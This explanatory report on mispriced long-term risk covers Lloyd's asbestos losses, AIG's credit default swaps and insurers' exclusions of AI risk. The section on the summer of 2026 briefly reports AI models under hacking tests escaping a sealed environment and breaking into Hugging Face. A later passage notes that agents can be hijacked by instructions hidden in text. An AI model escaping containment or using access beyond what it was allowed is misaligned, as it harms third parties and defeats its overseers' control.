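Much of the blame belongs to changes in the law that an underwriter in 1955 could hardly have foreseen. One piece of evidence is the reinsurance that Ralph Rokeby-Johnson, a leading underwriter, bought in 1974 for his syndicate's old American liabilities. The forecast of their eventual cost rose from about $35 million to $90 million by 1977 or 1978. Rokeby-Johnson later said that without asbestos the original projections were "about right", so his forecasters could apparently estimate ordinary liability claims well enough. But he also said he bought the reinsurance because he was worried about where American liability law was going, so an attentive underwriter could see the general danger by 1974, if not its size.

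The medical evidence was available too. Irving Selikoff and others published an important American study of asbestos disease in 1964. It came too late to affect the price of policies from the 1950s, but insurers could have used it to price later policies and to set all later reserves. Some people at the top of Lloyd's seem to have known little about the disease even in the 1980s. Sir Peter Miller, chairman of Lloyd's from 1984 to 1987, testified that he had not known the disease could take twenty years or more to appear, which the trial judge found surprising.

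However, a syndicate could not forecast claims from deaths alone. It also had to know which victims would sue which companies, how much cover those companies had, and what its own reinsurers would pay. Nelson dismissed talk of two million claims as a possible exaggeration. By 2000, 450,000 had been filed, which was well short of two million but nine times his own figure of 50,000. Another underwriter, Richard Keeling, thought the insurer Commercial Union had published alarming figures to encourage reform of American law, and had used lower ones for its own reserves. If he was right, the company had staked its money on the lower figures, which were wrong.

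The most serious charge was that insiders knew the reserves were inadequate and recruited new Names to share the losses. Names who had refused the 1996 settlement took this to court, where some called the alleged policy "recruit to dilute". In November 2000 Mr Justice Cresswell ruled that there had been no fraud and, according to Insurance Times, rejected the claim about recruitment. Insurance Journal (2001) reports that he nevertheless severely criticized several Lloyd's executives' conduct.

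The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the Names' appeal in July 2002, but it agreed with them on more points than Cresswell had. It held that Lloyd's brochures had told applicants that a rigorous audit system produced reasonable estimates of future claims, and that this was untrue from 1978 to 1988. But to win, the Names had to prove that Lloyd's knew it was untrue or did not care whether it was true. The judges called some questions about 1982 "worrying" and were not convinced by Lawrence's explanation that the auditors had mainly been concerned about inconsistency between syndicates. They still concluded that the evidence fell far short of proving dishonesty.

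The accused men's own investments were an important part of the defence, since people who knew a disaster was coming would probably have reduced their stakes. Of the 33 people whose honesty the Names questioned, 13 had put money into a syndicate run by Stephen Merrett, one of the underwriters who had taken over others' old liabilities. That syndicate eventually could not close its 1985 year. Twenty-one of the 33 had no insurance against their personal losses as Names, and Lawrence raised his own underwriting from £265,000 to £1.3 million over the period.

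This evidence is good but not conclusive. Just before the March letter, Lawrence had bought reinsurance for his syndicate's old years, which he called "sleep at night" cover in a private memorandum. Outhwaite's and Meacock's Names would then bear much of any further asbestos loss on his own syndicate. But he was also in the Merrett syndicate, where he had no such protection.

The court decided only whether Lloyd's had committed deceit, so its ruling does not show that Lloyd's treated the Names well. Earlier cases had established that Lloyd's owed Names no general duty of care, and failing to warn them was not enough for deceit. In 1995 a House of Commons committee rejected the conspiracy theory but found that people who joined from the mid-1980s had not received full information about the risks. Some Names won cases against the agents who managed their syndicates, including Merrett's. Fifty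 Names later tried to sue Lloyd's over its description of reinsurance to close, but they also failed, according to Insurance Post's *Names litigation thrown out by Court of Appeal*.

Honest people can still make estimates that suit them. Leaving many accounts open in 1982 would have alarmed existing Names, discouraged new ones and perhaps made it impossible for auditors to certify that syndicates were solvent. Like the students in Mayraz's experiment who predicted the wheat prices they hoped for, the underwriters had a reason to prefer one answer, and the evidence was uncertain enough to allow it. An independent legal panel wrote in 1993 that either the whole market had been negligent in closing the 1979 accounts or the accusation of negligence relied on hindsight. It preferred the second explanation, but thought closing accounts became harder to defend from 1985.

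In 1984 even the Inland Revenue misjudged the reserves, arguing that syndicates were setting aside too much and so reducing their taxable profits. Bryan Kellett, an underwriter, told its officials that "we are under-reserved". He was right, though he had a tax reason to say so whether or not he believed it. Lloyd's paid £42.5 million to settle the dispute.

### Liable for someone else's price

Unlimited liability could not make the original estimates accurate, because the Names who eventually paid had not made them. A Name who joined in 1982 at 31, as Sir William Jaffray did, could inherit claims on policies sold before he was born. His liability gave him a strong reason to ask what he was taking on, but not the means to find out. The two conditions most clearly missing were personal cost and timely losses. The underwriter who set the price in 1955 lost little or nothing when it proved wrong,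 and the claims arrived decades later.

By 1982, many of the people estimating the reserves were Names themselves and would lose money if the reserves were too low. They still underestimated the losses, as did insurance companies elsewhere. Their stakes are evidence that they believed their figures, but the figures depended on future court rulings and the number of future lawsuits, and nobody could reliably predict either.

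Losses eventually led the market to charge more. Premiums on American liability cover rose from the middle of 1984, and by 1988, Lawrence reported, syndicates were selling it with new policy wordings as well as at higher rates. These changes protected syndicates against new claims but could not raise the price of policies sold thirty years earlier.

American long-term care insurance, which pays for help at home or in a nursing home, went wrong later without any comparable change in the law. People typically buy it in middle age and claim in their eighties, so the insurer must guess decades ahead how many customers will keep their policies, how long they will live and what care will cost. Early insurers expected many more customers to give up their policies than did. If an insurer assumes that 5% of its customers will drop out each year and only 1% do, then after twenty years, ignoring deaths,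 it will have 82% of them left instead of the 36% it expected.

In January 2018 General Electric, which had reinsured many of these long-term care policies but stopped taking on such business in 2006, announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion and said it would put about $15 billion into its insurance subsidiaries over seven years. Insurers that sell long-term care cover directly can ask state regulators for permission to raise existing customers' premiums, so those customers pay part of the shortfall. The rest falls on whoever owns the shares when the company corrects its reserves.

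## Losses that fall on someone else: AIG's credit default swaps

The Names at Lloyd's paid for losses on policies that other people had priced decades earlier. At American International Group (AIG), the world's largest insurer by stock market value before the financial crisis, the head of the unit that sold the credit default swaps was still running it two or three years later, when the losses appeared. But he and his colleagues could have paid only a tiny part of those losses, and in September 2008 the company ran out of cash to pay the rest.

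### The top slice of a mortgage pool

A credit default swap is a contract in which one side pays a regular fee and the other promises to cover the loss if a bond's issuer fails to pay what it owes. It works much like insurance on the bond, but regulators did not treat it as insurance. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, AIG therefore did not have to hold a reserve against its swaps. The buyer also did not have to own the bond, so anyone who thought it would fail could buy a swap as a bet against it.

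AIG's worst losses came from swaps on collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. To make a CDO, a bank puts many bonds into a pool and sells the pool's income in slices. If some of the bonds fail, the owners of the lowest slice lose money first. Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of bonds and its lower slices add up to $200 million. The owners of the top $800 million lose nothing until the pool has lost 20%, and a loss of 25% costs them $50 million. Bankers called the top slice super-senior if the slice beneath it had the highest credit rating, AAA.

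The safety of the top slice depends on whether the bonds fail separately or together. Suppose the pool holds 100 equal bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing and paying nothing, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. If the bonds all fail together or not at all, it is one in 20. Many of the bonds in these pools were lower slices of other pools, which held American home mortgages, so a national fall in house prices could damage most of them at once.

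### What AIG sold

AIG Financial Products, which had more than 400 employees at its peak, sold the swaps, and its parent company guaranteed them. At the end of 2007 they covered $527 billion of debt (McDonald and Paulson 2014, *AIG in Hindsight*). European banks bought most of the cover on $379 billion of corporate loans and prime mortgages, because regulators let them hold less capital if they had it. The price they paid is therefore weak evidence of how likely they thought the loans were to default. AIG reported a loss of only 0.1% on this cover.

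Another $70 billion of the swaps covered corporate debt. The remaining $78 billion covered the top slices of "multi-sector" CDOs, which mixed mortgage bonds with other assets. These swaps produced 98% of the loss AIG reported on its swaps for 2007. The largest buyer was the investment bank Goldman Sachs, with 44 contracts covering $17.1 billion.

The top slice of one of these CDOs, Adirondack, paid 0.32 percentage points more than the rate at which banks lent to one another. An owner who paid AIG more than that for cover would have earned less than the interbank rate, so AIG presumably charged less. Even an annual fee of 0.32% on $78 billion of swaps would have brought in only about $250 million a year.

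AIG's own AAA rating, which very few companies had, made the cover attractive. Gene Park, a managing director in the unit, told the commission that nobody wants to buy disaster protection from someone "who is not going to be around".

### What the model measured

Gary Gorton, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania and a consultant to the unit, built the model it used to judge each deal. Forster (2010), who ran the unit's asset desk in London, describes the model in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. It started from the rating agencies' grades for the bonds in the pool, lowered some of them, and assumed that investors would recover unusually little from bonds that defaulted. It then applied default rates worse than those of the worst recession since the Second World War and calculated how large the lower slices had to be to absorb the losses.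 AIG added a cushion to that amount and covered only losses beyond it.

McDonald and Paulson report that, even under this severe scenario, the model gave a 99.85% chance that AIG would lose nothing. That leaves about one chance in 670 of a loss, and there had been too few recessions since the war to check such a figure.

None of the reviews that could have caught a mistake in the model produced an independent estimate. Joseph Cassano, the head of AIG Financial Products, says in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that the parent company's risk officers reviewed every transaction and that his unit reviewed the portfolio every month. But the risk officers worked from memos that the unit's staff wrote, which included the model's results, and the monthly and quarterly reviews also used the model.

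The model estimated losses from default but not what the slices would sell for, although AIG had promised many of its customers collateral if the price fell. Collateral is money that one side of a contract hands over as security and gets back if the loss never comes. Suppose AIG had covered a $1 billion slice whose price then fell by 10%. Contracts with the Royal Bank of Scotland required AIG to hand over the full $100 million. Goldman's contracts did not count the first 4% of any fall, so AIG would owe $60 million, and Merrill Lynch's did not count the first 8%, so it would owe $20 million. These allowances depended on AIG's credit rating. If the agencies lowered it far enough, AIG would owe the rest at once, even if no more mortgages had defaulted.

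### Stopping without hedging

AIG lost its AAA rating in the spring of 2005 after auditors found that it had manipulated its earnings. The unit kept selling swaps, and ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) puts that year's sales at $36 billion. Forster says he began to question the mortgages in July 2005, and that by early 2006 the staff had agreed to stop covering new deals that contained subprime loans, which are loans to people with poor credit. They thought lenders had become careless. But the unit completed the deals it had already begun. Between September 2005 and July 2006 it closed 37 deals, including one whose underlying assets were 93% subprime.

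The decision did not protect AIG from later mortgages, because some of the CDOs had managers who could replace old bonds with new ones. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), about 26% of the assets behind AIG's multi-sector swaps came from 2006 and 2007, when lending was at its worst.

The unit could have hedged by buying swaps from others, but it hedged only a little. Forster told the commission that hedging would have been prudent in hindsight, but that at the time it would have contradicted the analysis on which the whole business rested. That the unit hedged so little is good evidence that the staff believed the model, because if they had doubted it, they could have protected their firm and their pay by hedging more.

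### Fifteen months of collateral calls

In July 2007, Goldman asked AIG for almost $2 billion of collateral. *September 2008*, another chapter of the commission's report, says that a week earlier the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal regulator that oversaw AIG as a group, had concluded that the risk in the swaps was too small to measure. In August, Cassano told investors that he could not see a scenario "within any kind of realm or reason" in which AIG would lose a dollar on the swaps.

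AIG and its customers spent months arguing over what the slices were worth. Their contracts let them settle a dispute by asking other dealers for prices, but Forster says that by the autumn there was no market for the slices from which to get a price. AIG often handed over a compromise sum. Cassano says that his staff got every customer that made a large demand to reduce it steeply. In February 2008 AIG's auditors rejected an adjustment that had made the reported loss smaller, and Cassano left soon afterwards.

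The demands grew through 2008. McDonald and Paulson give these totals for the multi-sector swaps:

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had paid | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 31 July | $19.3 billion | $14.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 31 August | $22.2 billion | $17.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
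| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On Monday 15 September, all three big rating agencies lowered AIG's rating, and collateral demands jumped by $8.6 billion from the previous Friday's total. AIG had more than $1 trillion of assets but only about $9 billion of usable cash, because most of its liquid assets belonged to insurance subsidiaries, whose regulators restricted transfers to the parent.

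Like the swaps, AIG's securities lending business drained the company's cash. It lost about $21 billion in all. AIG's life insurers lent bonds to banks in return for cash, and AIG put most of this cash into mortgage bonds and similar securities. When the banks returned the borrowed bonds, AIG had to give back the cash, and it could not sell the mortgage bonds at an acceptable price. It paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. The next day, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion.

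### Who lost money

Selling cover too cheaply benefited the underwriter who could expect 49 bonuses, and it can also benefit a firm's owners if somebody else would bear most of the loss. Suppose a firm charges $100,000 a year to cover a $30 million loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year, and pays its trader 10% of each good year's profit. The firm loses an average of $200,000 a year before bonuses, but it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

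Now suppose the firm has $5 million of capital. In a bad year it can pay out that capital and the year's premium, $5.1 million in all, and other people bear the remaining $24.9 million:

| | Good year (99%) | Bad year (1%) | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trader | +$10,000 | $0 | +$9,900 |
| Shareholders | +$90,000 | −$5,000,000 | +$39,100 |
| The customer or taxpayers | $0 | −$24,900,000 | −$249,000 |
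| Total | +$100,000 | −$29,900,000 | −$200,000 |

The shareholders' losses are capped, so a price that is a third of the expected loss still makes them money. A customer who understood this would not buy, because the firm's promise costs $100,000 a year and is worth only $51,000 on average. Customers will buy only if they believe that the firm can pay or that a government will. AIG's high rating persuaded its customers that it could pay, and the government eventually paid.

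The unit's staff had more to lose than the trader in the example. Cassano testified that highly paid employees had to put up to 45% of their pay into the unit's subordinated debt, which ranks behind a firm's other debts if it cannot pay them all. They usually got this money back after an average of four to six years. An employee with a steady income who got the money back after an average of five years could have had more than two years' pay at risk.

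However, the staff's combined stake was small compared with the risk they took. AIG's swaps lost about $40 billion in 2007 and 2008, or roughly $100 million for each of the unit's employees. Under the plan, employees who left did not forfeit their deferred pay, so they remained exposed to the unit's losses but no longer had any say in its decisions.

Cassano earned more than $300 million between 2000 and 2008, according to CBS News' *Ex-AIG Exec Joe Cassano is Free, Rich and -- in His Mind -- Innocent*, and AIG then paid him $1 million a month as a consultant. He took no bonus for 2007 and proposed that AIG pay him later if the reported losses reversed, as he was confident they would, but AIG refused. This offer is some evidence that he believed what he said, though by then he had little to lose by making it. PropertyCasualty360's *AIG hit for ignoring warnings fat bonuses* (2008) reports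 that in March 2008 the board protected the bonuses of 70 top executives elsewhere in the company by excluding the unit's unrealized losses from the calculation.

Shareholders lost most of their investment. AIG's share price fell by more than half in the first six months of 2008, the company lost $99.3 billion over the year, and the government took a stake of about 80% in return for its help.

AIG's customers lost very little. The New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, that bought their CDOs and cancelled the swaps, and the customers received full value. If AIG had gone bankrupt, they would have kept the collateral they had already received, but they might not have recovered the other $11.4 billion. McDonald and Paulson calculate that this shortfall would have been less than 10% of shareholders' equity at each of the six banks to which AIG owed the most. But the banks would also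 have lost their cover against further falls in price. Insurance Journal reports that $2.9 billion of AIG's payments went to Goldman's own account. Goldman has long denied that it made any profit from the rescue.

The public took over the risk. *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017), a Congressional Research Service report, says the government committed about $182.3 billion to AIG and had paid out at most $141.8 billion at any one time. In 2010, the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion. The New York Fed later reported a gain of about $9.5 billion on Maiden Lane III and a sister company that bought mortgage bonds from AIG. Even if the public made money on the rescue, it provided the insurance that AIG's customers thought they were buying from AIG.

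### A wrong price or a lack of cash

Cassano maintained in 2010 that the swaps would have produced few if any realized losses if the government had not cancelled them. If he is right, AIG priced the risk of default correctly, and the collapse came from a panic that temporarily depressed the price of sound assets.

McDonald and Paulson tested this claim by following the assets until September 2014. By then, 12% of the securities in Maiden Lane III had suffered write-downs, meaning investors had permanently lost part of what they were owed. The write-downs came to only 1.3% of the original value, but the true figure was probably higher because many CDOs record write-downs only when they mature. Among the CDOs that had already paid off, write-downs were 5.6%. McDonald and Paulson also cite Cordell, Huang and Williams, who studied more CDOs and found that super-senior slices were written down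 by an average of 26% if created in 2004 and 44% if created in 2005.

Whether AIG charged enough depends on which of these figures is used. If it had charged as much as 0.32% a year for ten years, it would have collected 3.2% of the amount covered. That would pay for write-downs of 1.3%, but not 5.6%, let alone 26%. The largest figures are for the whole market, and AIG's own CDOs may have been better than average, though at least some of them did badly. Most of AIG's cover was on CDOs of the 2004 and 2005 type, and its staff had said that losses were almost impossible.

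Adirondack shows how panic and real losses could combine. In late 2008, Maiden Lane III bought $141.4 million of its top slice at 58% of face value. By July 2012 borrowers had repaid $48.8 million of the principal, and Maiden Lane III sold the rest at 62% of face value. The repayments and sale together brought in about 75% of the original face value. So the 2008 price was too pessimistic, but someone who had paid full face value would still have lost about a quarter of it.

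McDonald and Paulson note that we observe only one of the possible outcomes, but a single disaster can still be strong evidence against a stated probability. Suppose one model gives a 0.15% chance of a loss in a severe recession and another gives 5%. If the loss happens, the odds in favour of the second model rise about 33-fold.

Mispricing swaps and running out of cash are separate problems. A firm that priced its swaps correctly can still fail if it must hand over collateral during a panic, while one that priced them badly can survive for years if it pays only when losses become final. Insurance regulations barred the specialist bond insurers MBIA and Ambac from paying before actual losses occurred, yet *The CDO Machine* lists them with AIG among the firms that lost the most on CDOs, which suggests that the risk was mispriced. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had both a cash shortage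 and real losses.

Collateral calls also have an advantage, because they make an insurer feel a distant loss early. Asbestos underwriters had no such warning, and learned of their mistake only when claims arrived decades later. But AIG's customers did not ask for collateral while prices held up, and the unit had nearly stopped selling this cover by the time prices fell. The allowances in the contracts delayed the warning further, since AIG could build up losses of 4% or 8% before it had to post any collateral.

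### The same error at many firms

AIG's rivals could not correct its price because most of them had made the same mistake. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS kept large amounts of super-senior slices and lost heavily. Citigroup also promised to buy short-term debt issued by CDOs if no other buyers could be found, having estimated from its models that it was very unlikely to have to.

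The firms' estimates were also linked. Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies, rated CDOs largely by using its own earlier ratings of the bonds inside them, without examining the mortgages. Gary Witt, a former managing director there, told the commission that the agency had no good model for the odds of the bonds failing together, so its staff "made them up". When Moody's later updated its method, it relied on data from years of rising house prices. AIG's model then started from the agencies' ratings of the bonds. It lowered some of those ratings, which allowed for ordinary errors but not for a mistake that affected almost all of them.

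The agencies had little exposure, since they collected a fee for each deal and did not pay for defaults. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that investors had once been reassured when a CDO's manager, who selected its bonds, bought part of its lowest slice, but that managers put less of their own money into each deal as the market grew.

AIG's case is different, because the company kept the risk and its staff had deferred pay tied to the result. Like the bank chiefs who held on to their shares and the bond managers who bought houses near the peak, they stood to lose their own money if they were wrong. This probably made them more careful in some ways, since they reviewed their deals and withdrew from subprime lending before many competitors did, but they measured the danger with the same ratings as everyone else.

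Some people disagreed with AIG, and credit default swaps let them act on that view. In a 2004 deal called Abacus, Goldman bet against a collection of mortgage bonds and other securities, and about a year later it bought cover from AIG on the top slice. The investors who took the other side of Goldman's bet lost almost everything, and AIG eventually had to pay Goldman too. A sceptic in this market could therefore profit from an underpriced risk, unlike a stranger who thinks an insurance premium is too low. But buying cover from AIG added to the amount AIG would lose without showing it that its price was wrong. The first demand for collateral came about a year after AIG's exposure to property had stopped growing.

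## What insurers' refusal to cover AI risks shows

AIG covered mortgage securities because its staff thought losses on them were almost impossible. Insurers have responded to artificial intelligence in the opposite way, and many of the largest have obtained the right to exclude it from their policies. Insurers make money by accepting risks, so their refusal to cover AI is some evidence that it is dangerous. It is weaker evidence than a price, though, because an insurer has no exposure to a risk it excludes.

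### Exclusions on file

American insurers mostly use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes a firm's liability cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms arising out of generative AI. Of the two narrower versions described by Insurance Journal, one excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the other excludes injury or damage caused by products and finished work. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, an association of insurance agents.

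Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's, for policies that protect directors and professionals, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says an accusation alone might therefore trigger it. However, very broad definitions of AI may help customers. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* notes that if a definition is wide enough to include predictive text, customers can argue that the clause is ambiguous, and courts read ambiguity against the insurer.

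Counts of these exclusions differ depending on whether they include all records or only those in force. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state records and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Only Minnesota had none. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number filed, but that appears to be the number in force.

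Reported approval rates differ even more. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. CSIS and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeated the figure. Insuraviews, a firm that analyses filings, put the rate at just over 41% for 1 January to 21 April, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026). But regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of those filings, so more than half must have been pending, withdrawn, or in states where an insurer may use a form unless the regulator objects in time. The 80% figure probably leaves out most of these. On either count, regulators rarely refuse requests. When they do, they usually object to vague or overly broad wording, so their decisions are not judgments about how dangerous AI is.

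An insurer can also file an exclusion and never use it. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and CSIS reports that AIG has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. A Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and Bloomberg Law describes their use so far as limited. The thousands of records also represent fewer separate judgements than their number suggests, because seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings that Insuraviews examined and most of the wording came from one source.

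### What insurers will sell

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, with limits of up to $50 million. It agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the model exceeds it. Among the newer sellers, Armilla offers up to $25 million and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports cover of $2 million to $50 million across the market, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

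These policies are often narrow. The insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, although even developers cannot fully explain their own models.

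In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found no position on 969 of the 1,430 combinations. Of the other 461, sellers claimed to cover 243 and exclusions ruled out 91. The remaining 127 were "silent", meaning the policy was written without AI in mind and might or might not pay.

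Over half the stated positions offer cover, but Leung and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because they relied on marketing, not contracts. Two sellers, AIUC and the cyber insurer Coalition, account for 85 of the 243. The count also gives a start-up's policy the same weight as ISO's exclusion, although one law firm estimates that ISO's forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies. A companion study matched the same threats to 3,054 reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, which had no recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported because it rarely makes news, so the mismatch does not prove that insurers are covering the wrong things.

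### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Insurers had to ask whether their cyber policies would cover such a break-in. Most policies require a security event such as unauthorized access. An AI agent that a firm deliberately lets into its network could expose customers' data without a hacker or any initial unauthorized access.

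Insurers mostly clarified their policy wording rather than adding exclusions, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. QBE said it treated AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and Beazley said it was developing new cover. Some executives were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organizations and for costly decisions that an agent makes while working as designed.

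CSIS describes the market's reaction as "once again exclusion", citing an exclusion for AI agents that ISO was drafting. But ISO confirmed the draft on 10 July, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the draft cannot have been a reaction to the news. The exclusion was still under consideration in October.

### Five tests of insurability

The standard criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk come from Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, who set out nine in 1982. Later writers have condensed them. Five matter most here: losses should happen by chance, the insurer should be able to measure their probability, the largest possible loss should be limited, one customer's loss should not make another's more likely, and customers should not be able to cause or prevent losses at will.

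| Test | Ordinary AI errors | One model failing at thousands of firms | AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance occurrence | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Measurable probability | Partly | Barely | No |
| Limited maximum loss | Yes, with a policy limit | No | No |
| Independent losses | Mostly | No | No |
| No control by the customer | Partly | Yes for the firms using the model, no for its developer | No, if the developer is the customer |

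The frequency of ordinary errors, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, is often measurable. If a model gets 200 of 10,000 test cases wrong, its true error rate on cases like those is very likely between 1.7% and 2.3%. No hurricane reinsurer has evidence this good. But the estimate holds only while customers use the model for similar cases, and it does not measure what an error costs.

The cost is harder to estimate. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a misleading chatbot at Air Canada, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and concludes that AI claims have no stable average. But the list, which also includes a $25 million deepfake fraud, combines different kinds of event, and an insurer could price chatbot errors, fraud and copyright claims separately.

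Customers partly control these losses because they decide how much checking to do. Some losses are hardly accidental. An agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out is vulnerable to anyone who hides instructions in that text. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of these three abilities before buying insurance.

The risks in the second column are hard to insure mainly because they aren't independent. Suppose an insurer sells each of 1,000 firms $10 million of cover, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the firms' losses are independent, it will almost never face more than 30 claims in a year, so $300 million of capital is ample. If its owners want a 10% annual return on that capital, the insurer must charge each firm $130,000 a year before other costs.

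Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it fails everywhere at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion of capital to cover all the claims, and each firm must pay $1.1 million. Hardly any firm would pay that for cover worth $100,000 on average. Outsiders would see no AI insurance, though the expected loss is the same as in the market that works. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

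An AI catastrophe fails the third test by definition, because the harm would be too large for the responsible company and its insurers to pay for. An insurer asked to cover a $10 trillion loss would refuse whether it thought the chance was one in ten or one in 10,000, so its refusal carries almost no information about the probability. Many insurers sell liability cover without mentioning catastrophe, but this is also weak evidence of the probability, because a $50 million policy costs the insurer the same whether the harm is $1 billion or $10 trillion. Under Solvency II's one-in-200 standard, a catastrophe with a one-in-1,000 chance each year might not affect an insurer's calculations.

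These verdicts are less settled than the table suggests. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI fails three of Berliner's criteria outright: maximum possible loss, average loss and the insurer's knowledge of its customers. Leung and colleagues found that invented facts, the most common kind of AI error, meet all of Berliner's criteria. They disagree mostly because the think tank judged the technology as a whole, while Leung and colleagues judged one kind of loss under a contract that already limits the payment. Both can be right, but the customer still bears any loss above the policy limit.

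### Five reasons to refuse

Insurers could exclude AI for several reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

| Reason for excluding AI | Evidence to expect |
| --- | --- |
| Expected losses are high | Someone sells full cover at a high price, and specialist insurers pay heavy claims |
| Expected losses are unknown | Quotes for the same customer vary widely, and cover expands as records accumulate |
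| Losses would strike together | Insurers cover single failures but not widespread ones |
| The law is unclear | Insurers cover a firm's own losses more readily than its liability to others, and return after courts settle test cases |
| Excluding is a cheap precaution | Insurers obtain approval and seldom use it |

The evidence for high expected losses is weak, at least for ordinary errors. Small firms can buy AI cover for a few hundred dollars a year, a price that makes sense only if claims are rare or small, or if the seller is mistaken. Claims records would show which is true, but Leung and colleagues note that none of the specialist products has a published one.

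The evidence better supports the explanation that insurers refuse because they don't know how large the risk is. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market about AI and reported that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. It also said that insurers often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI at all. Suppose the chance of a $10 million claim could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The break-even premium is then between $10,000 and $500,000. If the insurer charges $200,000, careful firms will go without cover and leave it with reckless customers, so it may prefer not to quote.

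Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found that existing records leave much about AI risk uncertain. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes his study of four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. Over five years, the lowest rate would multiply cases by 3.7 and the highest by 11.2. Eling cautions that these rates also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting, so they are not estimates of insurance losses. In one database, physical harm was more than twice as common where nobody oversaw the system, but that may be because unsupervised systems do more dangerous work.

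Eling concludes that insurers can cover errors with clear causes and limited costs, but thinks simultaneous failures, losses with no clear culprit and extreme events without precedent are much harder to cover. This agrees with what insurers do. According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause "widespread" losses at the same time, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers one model's failure across many insurers' customers. Fear of simultaneous losses is therefore the best explanation for the lack of such cover.

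Umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's ordinary cover runs out, accounted for about 40% of insurers' AI exclusions and about 37% of their exclusions of every kind (5,498 of roughly 15,000). The AI share was not unusual, so it is not evidence that insurers fear very large losses from AI. Insuraviews' presenters had taken it to mean that insurers were protecting their top layers first.

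The law on AI liability is unclear. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that American lawmakers have not resolved who should be liable for the development of the most advanced AI. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and Li and Faure, in *The insurability of AI-related risks*, say it is uncertain whether the EU's other new rules will make AI easier or harder to insure. American liability insurers have faced legal uncertainty before with asbestos, when courts greatly increased the cost of old policies. Munich Re's cover avoids much of this problem because it pays when a measured error rate is too high, whether or not a court finds fault. However, a measured error rate is also easier to price, so the design could be a response to insurers' ignorance of AI risks just as easily as to legal doubt.

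Insurers file so many forms as a precaution, since an approved form costs little and the insurer can use it later against particular customers. Suppose an insurer would file with 90% probability if AI claims were going to be heavy and with 80% probability if they were going to be light. The filing would then be very weak evidence, and someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should raise the probability of heavy claims only to about 53% after seeing it.

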